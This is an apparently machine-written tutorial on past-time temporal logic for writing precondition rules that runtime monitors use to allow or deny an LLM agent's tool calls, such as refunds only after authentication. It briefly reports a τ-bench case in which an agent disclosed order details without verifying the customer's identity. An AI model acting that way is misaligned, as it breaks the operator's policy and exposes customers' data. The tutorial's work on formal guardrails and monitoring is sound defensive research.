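# Past-time temporal logic for rules that allow an agent's action only if something happened earlier

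## Preconditions on agent actions and the operators that look back

Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has already happened in a sequence of events. It extends propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") with operators such as *once*, which means "at some point so far", and *since*, which means "ever since that happened". Philosophers developed such operators to study tense, and computer scientists later adopted them to specify how programs should behave. They also suit a type of rule that people now write for software agents built on language models, in which the agent may take an action only if something else happened earlier. For example, a shop's agent may refund an order only after the customer has authenticated. A bank's agent may make a transfer only if a manager has approved it and no earlier transfer has used up that approval.

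A precondition rule allows an agent's action only if something happened earlier. The guarded action is the one the rule restricts, such as a refund or a transfer. The witness is the earlier event that makes the action permissible, such as an authentication or an approval. A cancelling event, such as a logout or a revocation, makes a witness no longer valid.

### The agent loop and its trace

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a list of tools (functions that look up orders, send money or delete files) and runs the ones it calls. A tool call consists of a function's name and arguments, in a fixed format that a program can parse.

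Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write the loop as five kinds of step:

1. Infer: the runtime passes the text so far to the model, and the model produces an output.
2. Invoke: the runtime finds a tool call in that output and adds a copy of it to the text.
3. Execute: the tool runs, returns a result and possibly changes something outside the model, such as a row in a database.
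4. Feedback: the runtime adds the result to the text, and the loop goes back to Infer.
5. Terminate: the model's output contains no tool call, so the text goes to the user and the session ends.

Only Execute changes the state of the tools, so any component meant to prevent a bad action, and not just report it, has to run before that step.

An event is one recorded step of a session, and the trace is the finite sequence of events so far, oldest first. In Kamath and colleagues' system, an event holds the tool's name, its arguments, some facts about the tools' state just before the call, and the result. The runtime appends the event at Invoke and fills in the result after Execute. A finer record stores the request and its completion as separate events. The distinction matters for witnesses, because a request to authenticate a customer doesn't prove that the customer was authenticated.

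One example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Its retail policy tells the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. A user who gave her name as Sofia Li wanted to return a camera and supplied an order number. The agent was running under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model compares outputs with a written policy. The agent still looked up the order at once and disclosed the details without authenticating her.

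A check of a single call cannot enforce a rule that allows an action only if something happened earlier. For example, an agent might make a call to refund 60 euros on order 4417. In one session, the customer authenticated two steps earlier. In another, a stranger typed in the order number and asked for the money. The call is the same string in both sessions, so a checker whose only input is the call must return the same result in both. It therefore either blocks the legitimate customer's refund or allows the stranger's.

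Many rules do not have this difficulty. For example, the same retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues enforce this with a lookup at the time of the call, which checks whether the payment method in the arguments matches the one on file for the order. The condition is on present data, so the past matters only to the extent that the database has recorded it.

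Authentication could work the same way, with an "authenticated" flag in the session that each refund call checks. The flag summarizes earlier events, so somebody has to decide which events set it and which clear it, including whether a logout or a failed second login clears it. A temporal formula defines what the flag should mean, and a program can derive the flag from the formula and update it with little computation at each event.

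### Truth at a position

A trace is a non-empty sequence σ₀ σ₁ … σₙ₋₁, where each σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions (basic yes-or-no facts) that are true at position i. A formula is true or false *at a position*, so the same formula may be true at position 2 and false at position 4. An atomic proposition p holds at i if p is in σᵢ. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) have their usual meanings at each position, and "p → q" (if p then q) abbreviates "¬p ∨ q".

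In Kamath and colleagues' specification for the Sofia Li case, an earlier identity lookup counts only if it found a user, the order exists, and that user owns it. A propositional formula represents all three conditions with one atomic proposition, say *auth*, and relies on code outside the formula to decide when *auth* is true.

The definitions of the four past operators are standard; Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, and Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, give the same ones. At position i:

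- Y p ("previous p") holds if i > 0 and p holds at i − 1.
- O p ("once p") holds if p holds at some position j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i.
- H p ("historically p") holds if p holds at every position j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i.
- p S q ("p since q") holds if there is a position j ≤ i at which q holds, and p holds at every position k with j < k ≤ i.

The forward operators mirror them:

- X p ("next p") holds if i + 1 < n and p holds at i + 1.
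- G p ("always p") holds if p holds at every position j with i ≤ j < n.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if there is a position j with i ≤ j < n at which q holds, and p holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j.
- p W q ("p weak until q") holds if p U q holds or G p holds.

Strong until requires q to become true at some point, but weak until does not. Forge's *Obligations and The Past*, a teaching page for a modelling language, gives the example of a car that stays stopped until the light turns green. Under strong until the light must eventually turn green, while under weak until it may stay red forever as long as the car never moves.

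*Tempus fugit*, a browser game built on these definitions, is a good first exercise because each spell is a guarded action. The player may cast a spell only if the formula on its card is true at the current turn. One card requires that rune N was active two turns ago, that runes L and T were active together at some time, and that rune S is active now. Suppose the turns so far were {L, T}, {N}, {S}, {S}. The player may cast the spell at the fourth turn but could not at the third, because N was not active at the first turn.

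The operators once and historically can both be defined using since. O p is equivalent to *true* S p, because with *true* on the left-hand side, the condition on the positions after j in the clause for since always holds. This leaves "there is a position j ≤ i at which p holds". H p is equivalent to ¬O¬p, which means that there is no position so far at which p failed. Y, S and the propositional connectives are therefore enough to express all the past operators.

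The formula Y p ("previous p") is false at position 0 of a trace whatever p is, because nothing comes before it. A rule that requires Y p therefore denies the action at the first event, while a rule that requires ¬Y p allows it there. Y *true* is false only at position 0, so its negation, ¬Y *true*, holds only there. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) abbreviates this negation as *first*, which past-time formulas can use to refer to the start of the trace. For example, H(*first* → p) means that p held when the session opened. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) instead defines *first* as "weak yesterday *false*". Weak yesterday is ¬Y¬, which is always true at position 0, and ¬Y¬*false* is equivalent to ¬Y *true*, so the two definitions agree.

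Every past operator except previous includes the present position. This is the usual choice in computer science, but philosophers mostly use "strict" versions that leave out the present, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. The strict operators are slightly more expressive. With a strict since, *false* S p means that p held at some earlier position with no positions in between, which is equivalent to Y p. The reflexive since, which includes the present, cannot express Y p.

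### One refund session, position by position

An example session has five events, at positions 0 to 4. The agent looks up a product in the public catalogue, the customer's authentication succeeds (*auth*), the agent requests a refund (*refund*), the customer logs out (*logout*), and the agent requests another refund. The atomic propositions *auth*, *refund* and *logout* are all false at position 0, and exactly one of them is true at each later position.

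| Formula | 0: catalogue lookup | 1: auth | 2: refund | 3: logout | 4: refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *first* | T | F | F | F | F |
| Y auth | F | F | T | F | F |
| O auth | F | T | T | T | T |
| H ¬logout | T | T | T | F | F |
| ¬logout S auth | F | T | T | F | F |
| X refund | F | T | F | T | F |
| G ¬logout | F | F | F | F | T |
| ¬logout U auth | T | T | F | F | F |
| ¬logout W auth | T | T | F | F | T |
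| refund → O auth | T | T | T | T | T |
| refund → (¬logout S auth) | T | T | T | T | F |

With the once operator, "O auth" stays true for the rest of the session after position 1, even after a logout. A condition that uses the since operator can become false again. At position 4, it is false because the only candidate for j is position 1, and the logout at position 3 comes between them. "H ¬logout" can't replace the since condition because it only requires that no logout has occurred, so it is true at position 0, before anybody has authenticated. The since condition also requires that somebody has authenticated.

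The until rows have the same two arguments as the since row, but they differ from each other at position 4. Strong until is false there because no authentication follows, while weak until is true because no logout follows either.

Every entry in a past row depends only on its own column and the columns to its left, while a forward entry depends on columns to its right, some of which may not exist yet. If the customer authenticates again at position 5, "¬logout U auth" at position 4 changes from false to true. If the customer logs out at position 5 instead, "G ¬logout" and "¬logout W auth" at position 4 change from true to false. The past rows keep their values at positions 0 to 4 whatever happens next, which is the main reason to use past operators when someone must decide now whether to allow a refund.

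### The shape of a precondition rule

A precondition rule nearly always takes the form

G(action → past condition).

G(refund → O auth) means that at every point in the session, if the agent requests a refund, the customer has authenticated by that point. The stricter rule, G(refund → (¬logout S auth)), also requires that the customer has not logged out since authenticating. In the example session, the simpler rule is true at position 0 because "refund → O auth" holds in all five columns. The stricter rule is false there because of the second refund.

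The implication is true wherever its left side is false, so the rule does not constrain positions without a refund. It permits a refund but does not require one, so a session in which the customer authenticates and the agent never issues a refund satisfies both rules.

The implication is wrapped in "always" so that it is checked at every position in a trace, not only the first. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer* explains that the modelling language Alloy evaluates a formula at the initial state of a trace. There is no past at position 0, so a bare "O auth" is equivalent to "auth" there. A past operator is useful only inside a forward operator that applies it at later positions. The primer's example, a file-sharing service in which each link carries a token, has the standard form of a precondition rule: always, if someone shares a file with a token, then historically that token was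 not in use.

Copying that example directly into a rule over an agent's trace would not work. In the Alloy model, a token is shared at one state and counts as in use only from the next, so "historically not in use", which includes the present state, can be true at the moment of sharing. In an event trace, the refund occurs at the present position. A rule against second refunds written as G(refund → H ¬refund) would therefore forbid the first one too, because H ¬refund is false wherever a refund occurs. The condition has to start from the previous position, as in G(refund → ¬Y O refund).

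Another convention replaces the outer G with H. Aminof and colleagues evaluate formulas of pure-past LTL, the logic with only the backward operators, at the last position of a finite trace. H(refund → O auth) evaluated there is equivalent to G(refund → O auth) evaluated at position 0, since both quantify over every position of the trace. Checking "refund → O auth" at each event as it arrives, and requiring that it never fail, is also equivalent.

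### Why a precondition rule is a safety property

Computer scientists classify requirements on programs by how they can fail. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Cimatti and colleagues state the formal definition for infinite sequences: a property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite initial part that no continuation can extend into a sequence that satisfies the property. Lecture slides on Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* explain that the bad thing is irremediable and can be recognised at an identifiable point.

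Every rule of the form G(action → past condition) qualifies. If a sequence violates the rule, the action occurs at some position i where the past condition is false. Whether the condition is true at i depends only on positions 0 to i. (Atomic propositions depend only on i; the connectives add no positions; previous and since refer only to positions up to i; once and historically can be defined using since.) So in any continuation of σ₀ … σᵢ, the action still occurs at i without its condition, and the rule is still violated. The same argument works if the continuations are finite, as agents' sessions are. In the refund session, the first four events do not violate the stricter rule, but the fifth does, and no later event can undo the violation.

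A rule can also require a later action, for example that every opened file must eventually be closed. Over infinite sequences, this rule is a liveness property, which means it requires something good to happen eventually. Kamath and colleagues' specification language can express it too, with a predicate called After. An unfinished session can't violate the rule, because the agent may still close the file, so their system runs an additional check when the model is about to end the session. A precondition rule needs no final check, because it can fail only when the agent takes the guarded action.

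Cimatti and colleagues recall a theorem, due to Chang, Manna and Pnueli and to Thomas, about properties definable in linear temporal logic (LTL), the forward-looking logic with X, U and G. Such a property is a safety property if and only if it can be expressed as G α, where α contains only past operators. A precondition rule is the case in which α is "action → past condition". Restricting rules to the form G α therefore excludes no safety property that LTL can define, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that α will be short or easy to write.

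### Where the operators came from

Arthur Prior introduced tense logic in the early 1950s, mostly for philosophical reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his interest in determinism, human freedom and an ancient argument by Diodorus Cronus that only what is or will be the case is possible. Prior had two operators for the past, P ("it was the case") and H ("it has always been the case"), and two for the future, F ("it will be the case") and G ("it is always going to be the case"). Hans Kamp added *since* and *until* in his 1968 doctoral dissertation and proved that, over continuous, strict linear orders, these two can express every temporal operator definable in first-order logic. This is a good reason to think that *since* is not an arbitrary choice.

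Temporal logic lost its past operators when it moved into computer science. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal reasoning as a unified method for verifying programs, with two main kinds of requirement. Invariance means that a condition holds throughout an execution; for example, two processes are never in their critical sections together. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow; for example, an operating system grants each request. The logic that grew out of this work, LTL, has the operators *always*, *next* and *until*, but none for the past. Understandably, nobody missed them at first, because Pnueli's invariants are conditions on a program's current state. A precondition rule, however, is an invariant whose condition refers to earlier events.

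Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck reintroduced past operators in 1985 with *The Glory of the Past*, which defined them over a bounded past, meaning one with a first moment. Aminof and colleagues cite them for pure-past LTL and for the hierarchy of properties in which safety is at the lowest level. Past operators add no expressive power to LTL, so the case for reintroducing them had to rest on making properties easier and shorter to write.

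Papers use similar abbreviations for different logics. Markey (2004), Bisping and colleagues and Practical Alloy all use "PLTL" for LTL with past, which has both past and future operators. In a 2020 paper on pure-past logics over finite traces, De Giacomo and colleagues used "PLTLf" for the logic with only past operators, which Aminof and colleagues call PPLTL. A theorem about one of these logics may fail for the other, and results on formula size are especially sensitive to the difference, so it helps to check a paper's grammar before relying on its abbreviation.

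## Writing a precondition rule as a past-time formula

People write policies for agents in English, and an English sentence usually leaves open several points that a formula has to settle. τ-bench's rule that the agent must confirm the user's identity before "any task", for example, doesn't specify whether the confirmation still counts after the customer logs out, or whether it ever expires. Five questions are usually enough to get from such a sentence to a formula:

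1. Which event is the guarded action?
2. Which event is the witness?
3. Which events cancel the witness?
4. How old may the witness be?
5. Given those answers, which operator expresses the condition?

### From the sentence to its events

Whoever writes the rule has to list the tools that "any task" covers, because "any task" is not an event in a trace. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print for this policy guards only the tool that retrieves an order's details. Covering the other tools takes either a separate rule for each or one rule with a proposition that is true at every call to a listed tool.

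The rule's author must also decide what counts as an earlier occurrence of the action. *Authoring temporal policies*, the documentation for AWS's rule language for agents' tool calls, distinguishes three events: a request that the policy engine authorized, a response after the tool succeeded, and an error after the engine refused the call or the tool failed. In the formulas below, the name of a guarded action stands for the request, and refused requests don't count as earlier occurrences. Otherwise, under a rule that allows an action only once, a refused first attempt would block all later ones.

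The witness is normally a successful event rather than a request, and it may cover several events. τ-bench accepts either an email address or a name with a postcode, so *auth* should be true after either lookup succeeds. The rule in Kamath and colleagues' example includes only the email lookup, so on its own it would deny a customer who had identified herself by name and postcode.

Careless matching causes the opposite error. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) recognised approvals by searching tool names for words such as "confirm" and "approve". Their first list included "ack", which also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack, and some read-only lookups counted as approvals until the team corrected the patterns. With such a definition, "O approve" becomes true after an event that approved nothing, and using a different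 operator would not fix the error.

The question that rules written in English most often leave unanswered is which later events cancel the witness. Explicit revocation is the obvious case, but the action itself may use up the witness, or the facts behind it may change. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against a formal policy. In that system, a customer's confirmation stops counting if the customer revokes it, if the agent has already used it, or if the stored data on which authorization depends has changed since the customer saw the proposal.

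The answers then determine the operator:

- If nothing cancels the witness, *once* is enough.
- If an event cancels it, the condition is a *since*, with "not that event" on the left and the witness on the right.
- If the guarded action itself uses up the witness, the *since* goes under *previous*, so that the present request doesn't cancel its own permission.
- If the witness expires, the operator gets a time window.
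- If the rule requires that something has not happened, the condition is a negated *once*.

*Previous* alone is rarely right in a trace of events, because "Y approve" is false at the transfer if an unrelated lookup comes between the approval and the transfer. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by letting the rule writer evaluate an operator over only the events that concern the same order, so that "previous" means the previous event for that order.

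### A catalogue of rule shapes

In each trace below, the verdict is about the last event.

| Rule | Formula | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only after authentication | G(refund → O auth) | auth, refund | lookup, refund |
| Transfer only if nobody has revoked the approval since | G(transfer → (¬revoke S approve)) | approve, revoke, approve, transfer | approve, revoke, transfer |
| One transfer per approval | G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve)) | approve, transfer, approve, transfer | approve, transfer, transfer |
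| At most one modification | G(modify → ¬Y O modify) | lookup, modify | modify, lookup, modify |
| Balance, then history, then transfer | G(history → O balance) and G(transfer → O history) | balance, history, transfer | balance, transfer |
| Preparing and auditing accounts exclude each other | G(prepare → ¬O audit) and G(audit → ¬O prepare) | prepare, prepare | prepare, audit |
| An approval expires after five minutes | G(transfer → O[0,5] approve) | approve at 10:00, transfer at 10:04 | approve at 10:00, transfer at 10:06 |

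The one-use rule is the least obvious of these. On the trace approve, transfer, transfer, at positions 0 to 2, it allows the first transfer and denies the second. At position 1, *previous* moves the evaluation back to position 0, where the approval makes "¬transfer S approve" true. At position 2, it moves the evaluation back to position 1, where the condition is false because a transfer has happened since the only approval. Without *previous*, the condition would be evaluated at the transfer's own position, where ¬transfer is false, so the rule would deny even the first transfer.

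AWS's version of the same rule doesn't need the *previous* operator, because it requires that no transfer has *completed* since the approval completed, and the pending request hasn't completed yet. If a transfer fails, AWS's version leaves the approval usable, while the formula in the table treats it as used. Sankar and colleagues chose the stricter reading for single-use operations, so that an agent can't repeat one while its outcome is still unknown. Either reading is acceptable, but whoever writes the rule should choose between them deliberately.

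If a revocation should also cancel the approval, both events go on the left of S: Y(¬(transfer ∨ revoke) S approve). Approvals don't accumulate under either formula. On the trace approve, approve, transfer, transfer, the rule denies the second transfer because a transfer has happened since the latest approval.

AWS's three-step example uses two rules. One allows a transfer only after a history request, and the other allows a history request only after a balance lookup. Together they enforce only the order of the three steps. Each rule requires the earlier step to have happened within the past five minutes, so the balance can be about ten minutes old at the time of the transfer. If something cancels the first step after the agent has taken the second, the transfer still goes through unless its own rule names the cancelling event.

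Mutual exclusion needs a rule in each direction. With only G(audit → ¬O prepare), an agent could audit the accounts first and prepare them afterwards.

The Chinese Wall policy from commercial security is a more selective kind of exclusion. It lets a person start with any company's files but then bars the files of that company's competitors. *A Framework for Concrete Reputation-Systems* (Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone, 2005) uses pure-past LTL to decide whether to deal with someone on the basis of past behaviour. Its condition for a company d in a group of competitors c is O d ∨ H ¬c, meaning that the person has either already opened files from d or opened nothing in the group. The paper evaluates this condition on the history before the new access. If the access is itself the last event of the trace, the condition becomes (Y O d) ∨ (¬Y O c). Putting a single *previous* in front of the whole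 original formula would deny an access that opens the session, because Y(O d ∨ H ¬c) is false at position 0.

The expiry rule needs timestamps. O[0,5] p holds at position i if p holds at some position j ≤ i and at most 5 minutes passed between j and i. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) explain the *once* operator of metric temporal logic this way in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*. MonPoly is a program that checks logs against such formulas. Kekatos and colleagues ran it on a short log they wrote for a rule that allows an export only if consent was given in the last 24 hours. With consent given at hour 0, MonPoly passed an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it passed an export at hour 60.

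A rule can also avoid referring to the clock by treating expiry as an event. Krukow and colleagues do this in a log-in example, where the program that generates the events also issues a *timeout* after 30 seconds without an attempt. For approvals, the runtime would add an *expired* event when a timer runs out. It would have to restart the timer at every approval, because otherwise the expiry of an old approval would cancel a newer one. The rule is then an ordinary *since* formula, G(transfer → (¬expired S approve)).

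### Mistakes in choosing and combining operators

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL, but it covers future-time formulas, so it doesn't show how often people make the mistakes below. Each mistake can be seen on a trace of two or three events.

**A revocable approval needs "since" rather than "once".** "O approve" stays true after a revocation, just as "O auth" did after the logout in the refund session, so G(transfer → O approve) allows the transfer in the trace approve, revoke, transfer. The correct condition is "¬revoke S approve". Many tests can miss this mistake because the two conditions agree on every trace without a revocation.

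Swapping the arguments of "¬revoke S approve" gives "approve S ¬revoke", which is true at every transfer, with or without an approval. The swapped formula holds if *revoke* was false at some position up to and including the present one, and every position after it was an approval. At a transfer, *revoke* is false at the present position, and there are no later positions to check.

Swapping the arguments in the one-use rule gives Y(approve S ¬transfer), a mistake that is harder to spot. The swapped rule correctly denies a transfer that comes first in the session, but only because nothing precedes it. On the trace "lookup, transfer", it allows the transfer even though nobody approved it.

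If a refund requires both authentication and a manager's approval, the condition is O auth ∧ O approve, which allows the two in either order. Using "or" instead of "and" would allow the trace auth, refund, which has no approval. This mistake is easy to make when the manual describes refusals. In "Refuse the refund if the customer has not authenticated *or* the manager has not approved", the "or" becomes "and" when the author rewrites the rule as a permission. O(auth ∧ approve) is also wrong because it requires both events at the same position, which is impossible in a trace with one event per position.

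The way a system combines its rules can also introduce an "or". In Sankar and colleagues' system, a call is allowed only if at least one *permit* is true, every applicable *requirement* is met and no *forbid* applies. Two prerequisites are therefore alternatives if written as two permits, but both are compulsory if written as two requirements.

AWS's engine denies every action that no rule permits. If the only rule is "allow a transfer after a balance lookup", the engine denies the lookup too. It then never records a completed lookup, so the rule can never be satisfied and the engine refuses every transfer. Adding a separate rule that permits the lookup fixes this.

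Circular rules have the same effect. One example in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only after a balance lookup, and another permits a balance lookup only after a transfer. Each works with the plain permit that AWS tells the reader to add. If someone copied just the two conditional rules into one engine, neither tool could ever run, because each would need the other to have run first. A search for violations wouldn't reveal the problem, because a session where neither tool runs satisfies both rules.

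In some settings, the earlier event that a rule requires cannot happen. AgentDojo is a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents in which the user sends only one message, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues checked its recorded sessions against rules that require an approval before any risky action. The user could not respond to a proposed action, so the condition never held and the rules flagged every risky action.

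### Counts, totals and matching arguments

The propositional operators can express "at most once" but have no numbers. "At most twice" is

G(modify → ¬Y O(modify ∧ Y O modify)),

and each further permitted modification adds another nested *once*. This is readable for a limit of two or three and hopeless for a limit of a hundred.

If each nested operator has its own time window, the windows add up, so the formula still doesn't enforce a limit per period. Suppose the limit is two transfers in any five minutes, and transfers happen at minutes 0, 4 and 8. The third transfer should be allowed, because the five minutes up to minute 8 contain only two transfers. But a nested formula with a five-minute window on each *once* denies it, because minute 4 is within five minutes of minute 8, and minute 0 is within five minutes of minute 4.

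Languages with a counting operator can express this directly. AWS's example counts the transfer requests from the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the call if the count exceeds three. As AWS warns, the operator counts events, not people, so a threshold of two approvals doesn't ensure that two different managers approved.

Propositional formulas cannot express some counting rules. Suppose the owner of the one-use rule does want approvals to accumulate, so that each approval authorizes one transfer at any later time. In Krukow and colleagues' recursive definition of the past operators, the truth of a formula depends only on the current event and on which of its subformulas were true at the previous position. A formula with n subformulas therefore has at most 2ⁿ states to carry forward. The number of unused approvals has no upper limit, so two different numbers must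 lead to the same state, and the formula will give the wrong verdict for one of them. A cap on unused approvals would make the rule expressible again, though the formula would be longer.

Running totals need aggregation, which means computing a sum or an average over past events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, similarly states that rates over a rolling window need a finite encoding, a metric first-order logic with aggregation, or a language for numeric streams.

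Basin and colleagues give an example in which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, and MonPoly doesn't report him because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. The formula has to include the position of each withdrawal because MonPoly works with sets. Without the positions, Alice's two withdrawals of $6,000 would count as one and she would stay under the limit.

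Rules about "the same account" need a way to compare arguments across events. A propositional *lookup* is true after the agent has looked up any account at all. First-order temporal logic adds variables:

∀x. G(transfer(x) → O lookup(x)).

The trace lookup(A), transfer(A) satisfies this rule and the trace lookup(A), transfer(B) violates it. The propositional formula G(transfer → O lookup) allows both traces. A separate proposition for each account could work if the list of accounts were short and fixed, but an agent can put any string into a tool call.

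Leaving out the arguments can also make a rule too strict. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel policy that forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the formula doesn't keep track of the route, one short route bars the agent from booking flights on any route.

### A decision table before use

A well-formed rule can differ from what its owner meant even if the program evaluates it correctly. Sankar and colleagues proved that their evaluator agrees with the formal meaning of its rules, but they note that such proofs don't catch errors in translating the written policy. One of their retail rules lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the original policy. In experiments, 158 of the calls that their system stopped violated this rule.

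A decision table lets the owner check a rule without reading the formula. AWS's documentation includes one after most of its examples, listing a few sequences of requests and the decision for each. To make one, the author writes short traces that end in the guarded action, evaluates the formula on each and asks the owner whether the decisions are right.

Suppose a transfer needs a manager's approval that is at most five minutes old, that nobody has revoked and that no earlier transfer has used. *Since* can carry a time window too, so a natural first draft is

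G(transfer → Y(¬(transfer ∨ revoke) S[0,5] approve)).

The table below gives the verdicts that the author expects, with times in minutes.

| Trace | Last transfer | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|
| transfer at 0 | deny | no approval |
| approve at 0, transfer at 4 | allow | the ordinary case |
| approve at 0, lookup at 1, transfer at 2 | allow | an unrelated event in between |
| approve at 0, transfer at 5 | allow | exactly five minutes |
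| approve at 0, transfer at 6 | deny | expiry |
| approve at 0, revoke at 1, transfer at 2 | deny | revocation |
| approve at 0, revoke at 1, approve at 2, transfer at 3 | allow | a new approval after a revocation |
| approve at 0, transfer at 1, transfer at 2 | deny | one use |
| approve at 0, approve at 1, transfer at 2, transfer at 3 | deny | two approvals, two transfers |

The draft gets the expiry row wrong. *Previous* moves the evaluation back to the approval, whose age at that moment is zero, so the draft would allow the transfer at minute 6 and equally at minute 600. The window has to be measured from the transfer:

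G(transfer → (O[0,5] approve ∧ Y(¬(transfer ∨ revoke) S approve))).

This version gives every verdict in the table. Unrelated approvals can't satisfy the two halves, because if any approval satisfies either half, the latest one does too.

Some rows are included because the owner may disagree with them. English descriptions of rules can be vague about boundaries, even when specialists write them. Kekatos and colleagues describe their consent rule as requiring a consent less than 24 hours old, but their formula also accepts one that is exactly 24 hours old. AWS's budget example denies the third transfer of 1,000 because the total would reach the threshold of 3,000. An owner who thinks of the budget as "up to 3,000" would want that transfer allowed. Disagreement over the row with two approvals is a larger problem, because an owner who expects the second transfer to go through wants a rule that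 the propositional operators can't express without a cap.

A table also needs at least one trace that the rule should allow, or a rule that denies everything would pass. The author should evaluate every event in that trace against all the rules in force, not only the last event against the new rule, to catch cases where another rule blocks the witness.

Checking a formula on a short trace also settles off-by-one questions. Krukow and colleagues' log-in rule should make a client wait after three failed attempts in a row, and they write it as ¬(Y fail ∧ Y Y fail ∧ Y Y Y fail). On the trace fail, fail, fail, the formula is true at the last position, because Y Y Y fail refers to a position before the trace began. It becomes false only if the new attempt occupies a fourth position. The rule therefore stops the fourth attempt if the system records each attempt before checking the formula, but only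 the fifth if it records them afterwards.

When an author is unsure which of two formulas to use, a program can list the traces on which they differ. With the events approve, revoke and transfer, there are thirteen traces of up to three events that end in a transfer. "O approve" and "¬revoke S approve" give different results for the last transfer in only one of them, which is approve, revoke, transfer. The owner then has to decide whether that transfer should be allowed.

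Anand and colleagues automate much of this check. One language model translates a manual into formulas, and another writes test traces from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts and sends any disagreement back to the translator, which can revise the formula or contest the label. A third model settles any remaining disagreements. They regard final agreement as some evidence, though not proof, that the formulas match the manual. The labeling model reads the same ambiguous English as the translator, so where the manual doesn't specify whether a revoked approval counts, both may make the same guess. The rule's owner can answer that question, and should confirm the final table before the rule goes into use.

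## Stating the same rule with future-time operators

Future-time LTL can also express precondition rules. "Refund only after authentication" becomes "no refund until authentication", written ¬refund W auth, which accepts exactly the same traces as G(refund → O auth). Past operators add no expressive power to LTL, so the choice between past and future operators depends on how easy the formula is to write and read, how long it is, and how easily a program can evaluate it.

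### From "once" to "weak until"

Let *act* be the guarded action and *pre* the witness. Then G(act → O pre) and ¬act W pre have the same truth value at position 0 of every trace. The proof has two cases.

1. *pre* never holds. Then O pre is false everywhere, so the past form requires that *act* never holds. In the future form, ¬act U pre is false because it needs a *pre*, which leaves the other way to satisfy weak until, G ¬act. Both forms therefore forbid the action throughout.
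2. *pre* holds for the first time at position m. Then O pre is false before m and true from m onwards, so the past form requires that *act* doesn't hold before m. If it doesn't, ¬act U pre is true, with m as the position where *pre* holds. Conversely, if the future form is true, *act* can't hold before m. G ¬act excludes it everywhere, and ¬act U pre excludes it before some position where *pre* holds, which can't be earlier than m.

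If *act* and *pre* first hold at the same position, both forms allow the action, because *once* includes the present position and *until* restricts *act* only at earlier ones. The formula G(act → Y O pre) requires *pre* to hold strictly earlier, as does the future-time formula ¬act W (pre ∧ ¬act). The distinction doesn't matter in a trace with one event per position.

The *until* has to be weak. With the strong until, ¬refund U auth, a session in which a customer browses the catalogue and leaves without authenticating would violate the rule.

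### Adding a revocation

When an event c can cancel a witness p, the rule is G(act → (¬c S p)). Following the value of ¬c S p along a trace helps in translating the rule. The formula is true wherever p holds and false wherever c holds without p. At any other position it keeps its previous value, except at position 0, where it is false.

The condition is therefore false over certain stretches of the trace. Each stretch begins either at position 0 or where c holds without p, and it lasts until the next p or the end of the trace. The rule forbids the action in all of these stretches, and ¬act W p, evaluated where a stretch begins, forbids it in that one. Covering both kinds of beginning gives

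(¬act W p) ∧ G((c ∧ ¬p) → (¬act W p)).

A second revocation within a stretch only repeats a restriction that already applies. The "∧ ¬p" is also unnecessary, because ¬act W p is true wherever p holds. The formula is therefore equivalent to (¬act W p) ∧ G(c → (¬act W p)).

The table evaluates the parts of both forms on the trace approve, revoke, transfer.

| Formula | 0: approve | 1: revoke | 2: transfer |
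|---|---|---|---|
| ¬revoke S approve | T | F | F |
| transfer → (¬revoke S approve) | T | T | F |
| ¬transfer W approve | T | F | F |
| revoke → (¬transfer W approve) | T | F | T |

The trace violates both forms of the rule. If a second approval came between the revocation and the transfer, "¬transfer W approve" would be true at position 1 and the trace would satisfy both forms.

However, the two implications fail at different positions. The past one fails at the transfer, the call that broke the rule. The future one fails at the revocation, which broke no rule, and its value there could not be determined until the transfer happened. The past form would be more useful to someone reading a log of failed positions.

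Other rules from the catalogue translate in the same way, assuming one event per position. F p ("eventually p") abbreviates *true* U p.

| Rule | Past form | Future form |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer per approval | G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve)) | (¬transfer W approve) ∧ G(transfer → ¬X¬(¬transfer W approve)) |
| At most one modification | G(modify → ¬Y O modify) | G(modify → ¬X F modify) |
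| No audit after preparing the accounts | G(audit → ¬O prepare) | G(prepare → G ¬audit) |

The ¬X¬ in the first row is *weak next*, which is true at the last position of a trace. With a plain X, any session that ended with a transfer would violate the rule, because no position follows the transfer. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues counted 31 survey answers that required too many or too few positions, and they list confusion between the two kinds of *next* as one cause.

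### Equivalent at the first position only

The past and future forms agree at position 0 but can disagree later. In the refund session (lookup, auth, refund, logout, refund), G(refund → O auth) is true at position 2 because the customer authenticated at position 1. But the formula ¬refund W auth is false there, because a refund occurs at position 2 and no authentication follows.

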